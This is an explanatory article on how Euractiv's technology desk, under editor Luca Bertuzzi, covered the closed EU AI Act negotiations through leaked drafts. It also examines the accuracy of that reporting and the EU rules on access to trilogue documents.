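# Euractiv's technology desk and its leak-based coverage of the EU AI Act

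## Euractiv's technology desk and the closed negotiations it covered

Euractiv is a Brussels-based news website that covers European Union (EU) policy. Between 2021 and early 2024, its technology desk followed the making of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Much of the law was negotiated in closed meetings, and the desk, under its technology editor Luca Bertuzzi, relied largely on non-public documents and accounts of those meetings leaked by insiders. In January 2024, Bertuzzi published the 892-page negotiating text. One view of this coverage is that it gave the public information the EU institutions were withholding. Another is that it mainly served the leakers and the professionals who could act on what they read.

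The French media publisher Christophe Leclercq founded Euractiv in 1999. It has about 50 journalists, with headquarters in Brussels and offices in Paris and Berlin. Mediahuis, a Belgian group whose titles include De Standaard, De Telegraaf and the Irish Independent, took sole control on 11 May 2023, a month before the European Parliament voted on the AI Act. The Irish competition authority (CCPC), which the companies did not notify until three months after completing the deal, gives that date in *Acquisition by Mediahuis N.V. of Euractiv Media Network B.V.* (2023). Euractiv was Mediahuis's first pan-European news brand. At the time, according to Press Gazette, it published in 13 languages and divided its work into eight policy "hubs", including one for technology.

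Euractiv's readers are mostly people with a professional interest in EU policy. In a late 2024 profile, the outlet listed them as politicians, policymakers, businesses, journalists, civil society and NGOs, and said its policy news and newsletters were free.

Euractiv's published rules are in some tension with leak-based reporting. The Trust Project, a group that promotes transparency standards for news, summarises them in *Euractiv Media Network*. Under these rules, Euractiv rarely uses unnamed sources and its reporters do not grant "off the record" interviews, but it will sometimes grant confidentiality to protect a source. Its AI Act coverage relied heavily on this exception. The rules also provide for two reviews of every article before publication, and any reader can propose a correction.

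### The desk and its editor

Luca Bertuzzi became an editor at Euractiv in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. He had previously worked in Brussels and London as a freelance journalist and consultant. As technology editor he oversaw four reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to his staff profile at MLex, the subscription news service he later joined. Having reporters in several capitals suited the subject because national governments send instructions to their negotiators in Brussels.

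Because Euractiv had five people working on digital policy, they could compare successive drafts of a technical regulation every week. A reporter who also has to follow NATO and Belgian politics has little time for this. According to the Council of the EU's *Live from Brussels II*, over two-thirds of the journalists accredited to the EU institutions are generalists in political reporting, and only 22% of respondents in a 2026 survey covered EU affairs exclusively.

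The desk's regular outlet was the Tech Brief, a weekly newsletter that Euractiv launched in 2019 and accompanied with a podcast of the same name. Some of the desk's AI Act coverage did not come from leaks. Late in the negotiations, the team interviewed Brando Benifei, one of the two members of Parliament leading the talks, on the record for a podcast episode. The subjects still open included law enforcement and foundation models (large AI models on which many applications are built). They also discussed possible "landing zones", Brussels jargon for the terms on which two sides might settle.

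Bertuzzi was still writing for Euractiv on 2 February 2024, the day the governments' ambassadors approved the final text. He left soon afterwards. By March, the law firm Taylor Wessing was billing him as "formerly Tech Editor at Euractiv" for its webinar *Tracking the EU AI Act*. MLex announced in early June 2024 that he had joined as senior AI correspondent. MLex said in the staff memo, reprinted by Talking Biz News (2024), that he had been "consistently ahead of the competition" on the AI Act. This is praise from a new employer, though the memo also mentions an AI policy award he had won that year for the same work.

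*MLex's Bertuzzi departing for Euronews* (Roush, 2026) reported on 31 March 2026 that Bertuzzi was leaving the beat to become chief political correspondent at the broadcaster Euronews. He probably moved some weeks later, because people citing his work in late April still described him as MLex's correspondent. By about September he was writing for Euronews about EU politics in general. The stories on his author page, Euronews' *Luca Bertuzzi*, include one that again draws on a leak, a draft of rules on children's access to social media.

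Euractiv's technology editor is now Natasha Lomas, previously a senior reporter at TechCrunch. *Natasha Lomas*, a speaker biography from MWC Barcelona, lists her as Euractiv's technology editor, and Resilience Media adds that she works freelance and manages a team of tech policy reporters. Neither profile is dated, but both mention the New World, the name the New European took in 2025, so they date from that year or later. Euractiv was still sending out its weekly newsletter under the name Tech Brief in September 2024, after Bertuzzi had left.

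### How much weight Euractiv carries in Brussels

The usual evidence for Euractiv's influence is the EU Media Poll, which the research company Savanta runs for the public relations firm BCW, now Burson. Euractiv came fifth in both 2023 and 2025. BCW's *EU Media Poll 2023* (2023) described it as one of the notable movers in the top ten, up six points on the year before.

The six-point rise means very little, because chance alone could easily produce a change that size in such small samples. Savanta interviewed 170 people in 2023, according to the methodology note in Burson's *EU Media Poll 2023* (2023). Only 20 were members of the European Parliament, while 60 worked for the EU institutions and 90 were "Brussels opinion formers". The previous year's sample was 213, as reported in MediaPost's *Politico Seen As Top New Source By EU Decision-Makers*. Burson's *EU Media Poll 2025 Launch* (2025)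 nevertheless called the next edition that included Euractiv "the definitive survey" of its kind. Three days after the results came out, Euractiv reported that the researcher behind the poll had admitted serious flaws in it, including the small sample. Euractiv had done well in the poll and had no obvious interest in discrediting it, which makes the criticism easier to believe.

Respondents in 2023 said insider access, expertise and quality of analysis were among the things they most wanted from a news source. Their interest in insider access is consistent with a market for leaked drafts. Only 15% considered MLex influential, far fewer than chose the general outlets at the top of the list.

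Surveys of journalists provide somewhat firmer evidence. The Council of the EU's secretariat surveyed the Brussels press corps in autumn 2021 and published the results in *Live from Brussels* (2022). Asked which media were most influential, 36% of respondents put Euractiv in their top three, according to Harding, in *Everything you wanted to know about the Brussels press corps*. It came third, behind the Financial Times with 71% and Politico with 61%. When the secretariat repeated the survey in 2026, Politico had 88% and the Financial Times 74%, while Euractiv had fallen to 26%, level with the news agency Reuters. Only 143 of 917 journalists completed the second survey, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But Euractiv was clearly one of a handful of outlets that other Brussels reporters watched, and it was more prominent among them in 2021, when its AI Act coverage was beginning,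 than it is now.

The same surveys show how much Brussels reporters depend on the people they cover. Off-the-record briefings by the EU institutions rank among the most important events in their working week. The share of respondents who rated the Council presidency's spokespersons as important sources rose from 34% in 2021 to 67% in 2026. The presidency is the member state that chairs the Council for six months at a time and drafts the Council's versions of proposed laws.

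### How the AI Act was made

Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each decide what they want to change. The proposal becomes law only when both have adopted the same text.

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, so lobbyists, reporters and citizens could read it as soon as lawmakers could.

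In the Council, the proposal went to a working party, a group of civil servants from the 27 governments who go through a draft article by article. After each round, the presidency rewrites the draft and circulates a new "compromise text" to the national delegations. Slovenia, France and Czechia, which held the presidency in turn, did most of this work on the AI Act. Governments respond with written comments and sometimes with non-papers, unofficial position papers they pass among themselves. Drafts at this stage are usually marked LIMITE, which restricts them to the governments and the EU institutions. Many people still see them, because each delegation forwards the text to several ministries at home.

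When the civil servants have settled what they can, the draft goes to COREPER, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to ministers. The ministers adopted the Council's position on the AI Act, called the "general approach", on 6 December 2022. The document was public, and it gave the presidency a mandate to negotiate once Parliament had its own position.

Parliament took six months longer. Its internal market and civil liberties committees shared the file, and each appointed a rapporteur to draft Parliament's position and later defend it in the talks. The rapporteurs were Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their draft report and the thousands of amendments tabled by other members were public, but the deals between political groups were harder to see. Rapporteurs and their counterparts from the other groups exchanged drafts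 of "compromise amendments", which went to members, their assistants and the groups' advisers. The two committees voted on 11 May 2023. On 14 June the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and published it.

From that day the public could compare three complete versions of the law, but could not see how negotiators were merging them in trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree the text of an EU law. The first trilogue began on the evening of the vote, and four more political sessions followed, one in July, two in October and one in December. The rapporteurs spoke for Parliament, and the Council presidency, which Spain held from July, spoke for all the governments. Between the political sessions, staff and officials held technical meetings, where they drafted most of the wording and decided which disputes politicians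 needed to settle.

Their working tool was the four-column document, a table with a row for every passage of the law. An invented clause shows how such a row works:

| Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Council's position | Draft compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school shall tell pupils when an AI system marks their examination. | A school shall tell pupils and their parents, in writing and in advance, when an AI system marks an examination. | A school shall tell pupils when an AI system marks their examination, unless national law provides otherwise. | A school shall tell pupils, in writing and in advance, when an AI system marks their examination. [National exceptions: still open] |

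Anyone could assemble the first three columns from published documents, so the news is in the fourth. In this example, Parliament has won written notice in advance and dropped its demand concerning parents, while the governments are still insisting on their exception. A parents' campaign group and a company that sells marking software would both want to know that before the next session.

The fourth column is also the least stable part of the table. Staff rewrite it after each meeting, and negotiators can reopen an agreed row as part of a larger bargain until the whole text is settled. Even a genuine leaked copy can therefore be a poor guide to the final law.

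Each new version of the table went to the negotiators, their staff, Parliament's political groups and the Commission's officials. The presidency also kept the governments informed, because it could not make concessions at will. When it wanted more flexibility, it sent the delegations a note setting out the options and asked the ambassadors in COREPER for a revised mandate. These notes went to all 27 capitals and showed where the presidency was prepared to give way. None of this material was officially published during the talks, although EU law gives people a right to request it.

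The official record of the period is thin. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of the AI Act has no entries between the general approach of 6 December 2022 and the political deal of 9 December 2023. It lists the Council's own milestones, so it would not be expected to include Parliament's vote, but it also omits the trilogues that the Council took part in.

The deal came after three days of talks. The politicians had settled the contested points, some only in outline, and their staff spent the following weeks in technical meetings turning these agreements into legal wording. Belgium took over the presidency on 1 January 2024 and prepared the text for the ambassadors. Bertuzzi published the four-column document at this stage, while the governments were still checking what they had agreed to. COREPER approved the final compromise on 2 February.

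The remaining steps were public and largely a formality. Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May. The Act was published in the EU's Official Journal in July and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The institutions have since used the same procedure to amend the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which among other things postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, reached a deal with Parliament on 7 May and gave its final approval on 29 June. Getting from the Council's position to a deal took eight weeks, compared with a year for the original law.

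## What the desk reported and how accurate it was

The desk's best-documented disclosures about the AI Act come from the last four months of the talks. No rival outlet is known to have had the same material, except where the list names one.

- 17 October 2023: the Spanish presidency's options paper for the fourth trilogue, with possible concessions on foundation models. Some AI companies also knew what was in it.
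- 7 November: the presidency's first draft of duties for developers of foundation models.
- 8 November: the reply from Parliament's rapporteurs, with criteria for identifying the most powerful models.
- 10 November: the breakdown of a technical meeting, which put the whole law in doubt. A German rival reported it three days later.
- 19 November: a non-paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Three other news organisations had it too.
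- 7 to 9 December: the terms of the political deal, partly from unpublished working texts. Parliament issued its own summary when the talks ended.
- 22 January 2024: the complete negotiating text. A rival described the same document the next day.
- By 24 January: a second leaked document, on the AI Office, the Commission body that was to oversee AI models. The Next Web's *Leaked EU AI Act is 'a wake-up call for organisations'* (2024) credits this one to Euractiv as well.
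- 2 February: France's failed attempt to gather opposition before the ambassadors' vote.

The first big leak of the AI Act was the Commission's own draft, which came out a week before the official proposal. Politico had it first, not Euractiv. Heikkilä (2021), in *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence*, described the draft on 14 April from a copy Politico had obtained. Bloomberg also had a copy that morning (Bloomberg Law, *EU Set to Ban Surveillance, Start Fines Under New AI Rules*, 2021), but Business Recorder's *EU wants to ban use of AI for surveillance* credited Politico with the first report. Bertuzzi became an editor at Euractiv only that month.

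Euractiv also had competition in covering the Council's drafts. In May 2022, Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable* reported on a French compromise text that the governments' working party had just examined. Agence Europe is a subscription news bulletin in Brussels, so fewer people would have seen its account.

### The dispute over foundation models

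The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and the rules for foundation models came later. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) traces the change. The Council's Czech presidency proposed that general-purpose AI should meet the high-risk requirements if it could be used for a high-risk purpose. Parliament went further in June 2023 when it introduced the term "foundation model" into the text and gave developers duties regardless of the eventual application's risk.

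Spain therefore had to find a compromise. Its options paper, which Euractiv reported before the trilogue of 24 October, proposed a tiered approach. All foundation models would face transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones would face additional duties. These details also appear in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement the industry group issued with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies on the day of the trilogue.

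The presidency's draft of 7 November turned the idea into duties. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate and enforce some of them, after a complaint or on its own initiative. It could demand access to a model, and would have to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model fail, for "high-impact" models. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also listed audits among the stricter duties.

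The plan depended on the criteria for separating the tiers. The rapporteurs' offices sent a first set to other members of Parliament the day after the presidency circulated its draft. Euractiv reported these criteria before the members met to discuss them.

The talks broke down on 10 November. At a technical meeting that day, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the tiered approach to be withdrawn, according to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. Euractiv reported the same day that the entire law was at risk.

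One side in a negotiation can gain by telling a reporter that talks are about to collapse, but a participant confirmed this claim under his own name. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, spoke to the IAPP the following Wednesday for *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. He said that "as we in Parliament left the room" he would have put the law's chances at 10% at most, but by the interview he put them back at 50%. Tudorache, one of the rapporteurs, told the same conference that foundation models were the "most difficult" of three open issues, alongside police use of biometric identification and the division of enforcement between Brussels and the member states. The German news service Table.Media also reported the breakdown on 13 November in *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023).

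The three governments set out their alternative in a non-paper, which several newsrooms reported between 18 and 20 November. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) described codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Sanctions would follow only after systematic breaches of the codes and a "proper" analysis of what had gone wrong. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* added that developers would publish data sheets covering their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, working from Reuters' report, explained that "mandatory self-regulation" meant companies could choose whether to sign up, but the rules would bind those that did.

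Table.Media's *AI Act: Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023) was also based on a copy of the non-paper. Four newsrooms described the same terms, so there is little reason to doubt this part of Euractiv's report. An unnamed Parliament official also told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war", but nobody outside the newsroom can check who said it or how many colleagues agreed.

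The governments argued on principle that the law should regulate what people do with AI, so its rules should apply to general-purpose systems and their uses, and that legislators should not impose untested norms on the underlying models. They also wanted to protect two start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with American developers. Italy had no leading start-up of its own.

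Parliament answered that exempting the most powerful models would leave the whole burden on smaller companies, as Bertuzzi (2024) later summarised it. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, for example, cannot see how that company trained it and may be unable to correct any problems it finds. Bertuzzi credited researchers at Stanford with helping members of Parliament see why the law should deal with problems at their source.

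Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The ambassadors gave Spain a revised mandate in two meetings, on 29 November and 1 December. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach just before the second meeting.

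The final trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December. After 22 hours the negotiators had a provisional agreement on AI models but were still far apart on law enforcement. They took a break and finished late on Friday night. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, put the total at 37 hours in his *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). Bertuzzi followed the session closely. When he asked a question at the closing press conference, someone called out "who's your source?" and the negotiators laughed, according to *EU AI Act: Everything in One Place*, an online guide for researchers and journalists.

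The deal kept the tiers, and the clearest official account is the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a restricted note that the Belgian presidency wrote for the ambassadors. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies building on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

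A model falls into the stricter group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used. The Commission can also designate individual models. The Council's mandate had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. The three governments did win a concession that lets developers show they comply by following codes of practice drawn up with industry. The duties are still binding, and the Commission can write common rules if the codes prove inadequate.

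### The publication of 22 January 2024

The Belgian presidency sent the governments the full legal text on Sunday 21 January, and on Monday Bertuzzi posted all 892 pages on LinkedIn. He said he had taken "the rather unprecedented decision to publish the final text" given "the massive public attention" to the law, as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*.

Until then the desk had mostly described and quoted from leaked documents, but anyone could read this one and, at least in principle, check Euractiv's account against it. The file was the four-column document, with changes marked in the last column. Shortly afterwards Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, posted a 258-page version containing only the new text. Lewis Silkin's *Updated draft of the EU AI Act leaked* (2024) called this "(slightly) more manageable", since the first 82 pages were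 recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose.

The document was genuine. Table.Media's *AI Act: Final text under review* (2024) reported on 23 January that the presidency had sent out an 892-page file over the weekend. Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) reported that the presidency sent governments the official compromise text with its analysis on 26 January, which the Council still marked LIMITE.

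"Final text" slightly overstated the document's status. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024) used a more cautious term. The governments had not yet approved the wording, and the institutions' lawyer-linguists, who check EU laws for consistency across languages, had not yet revised it. They later renumbered the articles, moving the rules on fines from Article 71 to Article 99 and the start dates from Article 85 to Article 113, so anyone still working from the leaked copy will cite the wrong provisions.

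Government officials saw the complete text only a day before the public did. They discussed it on 24 January, and most delegations withheld their approval because they had too little time to read it properly. Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated the AI Act for the German chancellery, told Tech Monitor that the schedule was "incredibly tight".

By Bertuzzi's account, France spent the remaining days trying to delay the vote and to gather enough opposition to change or reject the deal. Belgium refused to reopen the text. Germany decided to support the deal in the final week, after its digital minister, Volker Wissing, became isolated within the governing coalition. Italy held the G7 presidency, with AI high on the agenda, and did not want a public fight. The French government was itself divided. The economy ministry was critical of the deal, while the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright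 holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for police.

On 2 February all 27 ambassadors approved the text, with France attaching "strict conditions" on how the law would be applied. The vote is on record, but the account of French manoeuvring rests on Euractiv's unnamed sources. That account does fit the opposition France had expressed openly since November.

### Checking the reports against the adopted law

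The best test of the desk's accuracy is an interview Bertuzzi gave on 9 December 2023, hours after the deal. Hendrix (2023) took him through the terms one by one in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, for the website Tech Policy Press. Bertuzzi said he had seen "a couple of working text", that some articles had no agreed wording yet, and that the figures might change. The table compares his answers with the version the Council of the European Union adopted in May 2024.

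| Subject | Bertuzzi, 9 December 2023 | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for a banned use of AI | A minimum of €35 million, rising to 6.5% of global turnover | Up to €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher |
| Fine for breaching high-risk duties | A minimum of €15 million and/or 3% | Up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| Fine for lesser violations | €500,000 and 1.5% | Up to €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher, for giving authorities false information |
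| Start of the bans | Possibly after 6 months | After 6 months |
| Start of most other rules | After 24 months | After 24 months, with some at 12 and some at 36 |

The worst mistake is the word "minimum". Article 99 sets ceilings, and authorities can fine a company any amount below them. For a large company, the ceiling for a banned use is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. At a turnover of €300 million, 7% is €21 million, so the ceiling is €35 million. At €1 billion, it rises to €70 million. €35 million is therefore the lowest the ceiling can be for a large company, which may be how the confusion arose. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €1.4 million. A reader who took Bertuzzi literally would have thought a single violation could cost that start-up more than its annual turnover.

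The 6.5% figure was already out of date when Bertuzzi gave it. European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the press release on the deal, was for once the better source and already had 7%. Agence Europe also correctly wrote that fines could be "capped" at €35 million or 7%. The presidency's January note shows that 6.5% was the limit in the Council's negotiating mandate, so Bertuzzi was probably relying on a working text from before the final deal.

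His €500,000 figure was also wrong at the time, since Parliament's release gave €7.5 million, but the 1.5% he reported with it was correct. Parliament had the same percentage in December, and the institutions later reduced it to 1%.

He did much better on the bans. He correctly listed social scoring, manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. He also knew about the safety exception that allows a system to detect a driver falling asleep. And he reported a ban on predicting from someone's personal traits whether they will commit a crime, which Parliament's press release left out of its list of banned applications.

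Bertuzzi was less reliable on biometrics. He said that Parliament had secured a ban on "any system" that sorts people by traits such as race or religion, while the presidency called the same provision "very limited". The presidency had a reason to play the ban down, because it was selling the deal to governments that wanted few restrictions, but "any" was still too broad. Bertuzzi also expected similar rules for police use of live identification and searches of recorded footage. The final text bans live identification with exceptions, but treats searching recordings as a high-risk use and allows it with safeguards. He had warned that nobody had seen the wording.

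Even a genuine leaked text could mislead, as the start dates for high-risk AI show. Obligations would apply 36 months after the law entered into force for systems covered by existing EU product legislation, such as the rules for lifts and toys, and after 24 months for other high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants. On the day of the leak, the IAPP's Joe Jones highlighted the 36-month period as if it applied to all high-risk AI.

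The mistake is understandable because Article 113, as adopted, allows 36 months for "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations". Article 6 defines high-risk AI, but only its first paragraph deals with regulated products, so a reader who overlooks the "(1)" will apply the delay to all high-risk systems. A recruitment software company that made this mistake would have planned for August 2027 when its deadline was August 2026. Euractiv got this right on 2 February, when it limited the extra year to systems that need a third-party assessment under other EU rules. *Application of the AI Act*, a timeline from the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, makes the same distinction.

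Bertuzzi's forecasts of the legislative calendar were less accurate, partly because the institutions changed their plans. In December he expected the law to enter into force in the spring, but it did so in August. In February he gave 10 and 11 April as the provisional dates for Parliament's vote, which took place on 13 March.

Further differences between the old articles and today's law come from the 2026 amendments rather than errors in the reporting. The amendments postponed the start dates for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for regulated products, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. They also added provisions to the article on banned practices, and these provisions have applied since 2 December 2026.

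## Whether the leaks made up for official secrecy

The best argument for Euractiv's coverage is that it gave the public information the institutions should have published. EU citizens have a right to follow lawmaking, including the bargaining before the votes. During the AI Act talks, the institutions published their opening positions and the result but little of what happened in between. Euractiv's readers could learn of a proposed compromise while there was still time to object to it.

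### The right to see the fourth column

The main court ruling on trilogue documents began with a request from Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official. In 2015 he asked for the four-column documents from several trilogues then under way. Parliament found seven and released five in full. It withheld the fourth column of the other two, which concerned a law on the police agency Europol.

Parliament argued that publication would expose its negotiators to public pressure and force them to decide too early what to concede. It also expected the Council presidency to become more guarded. It added that a draft could mislead readers about what each side wanted, because "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The Council and the Commission went further and asked for a general presumption that the fourth column stays secret during the talks.

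The General Court rejected that presumption in *De Capitani v European Parliament* (2018). Parliament had told the judges that 70 to 80% of EU laws went through trilogues, and that the two legislators then adopted most agreements without substantial changes. Citizens who have to wait for the final text therefore miss the decisive stage. The judges considered public pressure a normal part of democratic lawmaking and thought readers could understand that a draft might change. An institution can still refuse access, but it must explain how releasing the particular document would seriously undermine its decision-making, which Parliament had not done. The Europol tables contained ordinary legislative drafting, many empty cells and no sensitive police information.

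The ruling covers documents that someone requests. It did not oblige the institutions to publish anything on their own initiative, and it left open how far they could protect their private negotiating plans.

Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, took up the second question in 2021. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overrule them. Her *Decision on the Council of the EU's refusal* concerned a law on car emissions. The Council had used the four-column format for its own instructions to the presidency, including red lines and possible concessions. O'Reilly accepted that the Council could withhold these instructions while talks continued, because Parliament had not seen them either. But she said the public should have access to whatever the institutions had presented to each other in the negotiations. Once the two sides had settled a point, she said, the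 Council should also release its strategy on that point.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Parliament dealt with a request* (2023) concerned a problem of delay. On 7 February 2022, four civil society organisations asked Parliament for the latest four-column document on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Parliament sent them a link to an old version, which they knew was out of date because they had seen leaked documents. It released the right one on 27 April, about a month after the negotiators had reached a deal.

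In her decision of 24 July 2023, while the AI Act talks were under way, O'Reilly found maladministration and told Parliament that it should consider publishing four-column documents proactively whenever possible. According to the European Ombudsman's (2023) note of an earlier meeting with her staff, Parliament's officials said it had not refused access to documents from legislative negotiations since 2018, but had no duty to publish them unasked. Systematic publication would need a political decision by its Bureau, the body that runs Parliament's administration. One of the other two institutions had also been reluctant to release the document during the talks.

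An institution can meet every deadline for answering a document request and still be too slow for a trilogue. It has 15 working days to answer, or 30 in exceptional cases, and up to 30 more if the applicant appeals. If someone had requested the presidency's draft on foundation models on 7 November 2023, the day Euractiv reported it, Parliament could lawfully have waited until 28 November to answer, or until 19 December with an extension. The first date is after the talks broke down on 10 November, and the second is after they ended in a deal on 9 December.

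### How secret the AI Act talks were

Parliament did publish one four-column document on the AI Act. In *Trilogue AI Act*, Vranken (2023) asked for the latest version on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. Parliament registered his request on 19 July and replied that the document, dated 23 June, was already on a committee's web page. *Three column AI Act* (Schmalenberger, 2023) shows that another applicant had received the same answer, although Parliament first wrote to him about a different AI law.

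This document cannot have revealed much about the bargaining. By 23 June the negotiators had held only the opening trilogue, where they outlined their priorities. They agreed on the first parts of the text on 18 July, the day before Parliament registered Vranken's request. The version Parliament directed him to was therefore almost certainly out of date, as in the Digital Markets Act case, where his organisation had been one of the four complainants.

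The Spanish presidency sent later versions of the table to the ambassadors in notes. The first of these, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dates from 25 September. Its fourth column has draft wording for dozens of articles, with green rows for text provisionally agreed with Parliament and red rows for disputes left to the politicians. The public may have been able to read this version during the talks, because the European Parliament links to it in its October 2023 summary of the negotiations. But the summary also has a December 2024 date, so someone could have added the link later.

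Euractiv was ahead of any known official release of the next two notes:

- **17 October.** The presidency's note for the fourth trilogue carried the LIMITE marking. Euractiv described a presidency document shared that day, with the same purpose, before the negotiators met on 24 October. It was almost certainly the same paper.
- **24 November.** The presidency sent the ambassadors the first half of its proposals for the final trilogue, again marked LIMITE. Euractiv had reported on them by 27 November, two days before the ambassadors discussed them.

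Both notes are now on the Council's public server, but neither shows when the Council released it. It may have released them within weeks or only after the law was finished.

Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, was another unofficial source of drafts. He built a public collection of AI Act documents. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Documents* page lists 20 Council texts from November 2021 to November 2022, before the trilogues began. A determined reader could follow much of the Council's earlier work there, although the list does not show how soon Zenner posted each text.

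Requests for other AI Act papers could take far longer. The European Ombudsman (2024) handled a complaint from a man who had asked the Commission in April 2023 for its trade department's correspondence about the law. He received no reply within the time limit, and none when he appealed. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force.

Campaigners cited the AI Act as an example of what was wrong with closed talks. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl collected more than 17,100 signatures for a petition to end secret trilogues and publish the key documents. They handed it to Katarina Barley, a vice-president of Parliament, in the months after the Ombudsman's July decision. The groups complained that secrecy helped well-connected lobbyists most.

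### Which leaks the public had a right to see

Under the Ombudsman's 2021 test, the public had a strong claim to some of what Euractiv reported and a weaker claim to the rest. The presidency's draft on foundation models, which Euractiv reported on 7 November, had already gone to Parliament's rapporteurs, who were preparing their reply. Because the draft was already part of the negotiations, the institutions would have needed a specific reason to withhold it.

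The note of 24 November is a harder case because it contained the presidency's advice to its own side. Parliament wanted some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before deploying it, which the Council's position did not require. In the note, which the Council of the EU has since released, the presidency told governments that accepting some form of this obligation was "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal. It proposed a lighter version covering only public bodies and private providers of services of general interest. A negotiator for Parliament who read the note would have known that the presidency was ready to accept the obligation in principle, and could have held out for more on the details. O'Reilly thought the Council could withhold this kind of information until the two sides had settled the point.

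That argument no longer applied in January 2024. The negotiators had struck their bargain, yet the complete text still carried the LIMITE marking. The Council's own policy explains the timing. In a list of documents for release, the Council of the EU (2019) included the final outcome of negotiations, but only after the ambassadors had examined it. The ambassadors endorsed a revised policy in July 2020, as the Council of the EU (2020) later reported. (The presidency's note proposing it, titled "Strengthening legislative transparency", was itself marked LIMITE.)

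Under this policy, the public could expect the AI Act text once the ambassadors had approved it on 2 February. Bertuzzi published it on 22 January, eleven days earlier, when governments could still reject it.

The Council followed much the same pattern in 2026, when the institutions negotiated the Digital Omnibus on AI. A presidency draft of 12 February, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), was marked LIMITE but was on the Council's public server by 7 April. The trilogues had begun by then, and the deal was still a month away. The Council published the agreed text on 13 May, the day the ambassadors confirmed the deal.

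The fourth column was again the hardest part to get. By 17 April the presidency had agreed most of the Omnibus with Parliament, and it sent the ambassadors a four-column document with the agreed rows in green. The news service Table.Media hosts a copy of this note from the Council of the EU (2026), but it is unclear whether the Council had also released it. Someone relying on official publication could read the Council's earlier draft during the talks and the final text promptly afterwards, but could not count on seeing the compromises while they were being negotiated.

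### Who used the reporting

The clearest evidence that professionals used Euractiv's reports comes from the IAPP. Its *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023) passed on Euractiv's account of the fourth trilogue a day after the meeting, naming Euractiv as the source. *EU AI Act negotiations enter critical stretch* (2023), also from the IAPP, did the same with Euractiv's report on the note of 24 November.

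Readers can now check both reports against the Council's papers. Euractiv reported that the fourth trilogue produced an agreement on classifying high-risk systems but only general guidance on powerful models. The presidency told the ambassadors much the same in the November note. Euractiv was also right that the rules on foundation models, access to source code and penalties would follow in a second batch for 1 December.

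The influence of Euractiv's 10 November story about the breakdown over foundation models is much harder to trace. The IAPP had its own interview with Zenner, and Table.Media had the news by 13 November. Before the next technical meeting on 14 November, Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* described the opposition from France, Germany and other governments. Anyone who joined the debate after that, as contributors to the legal site Verfassungsblog did, could have learned of the breakdown from several sources. The governments and the members of Parliament leading the talks already knew about it.

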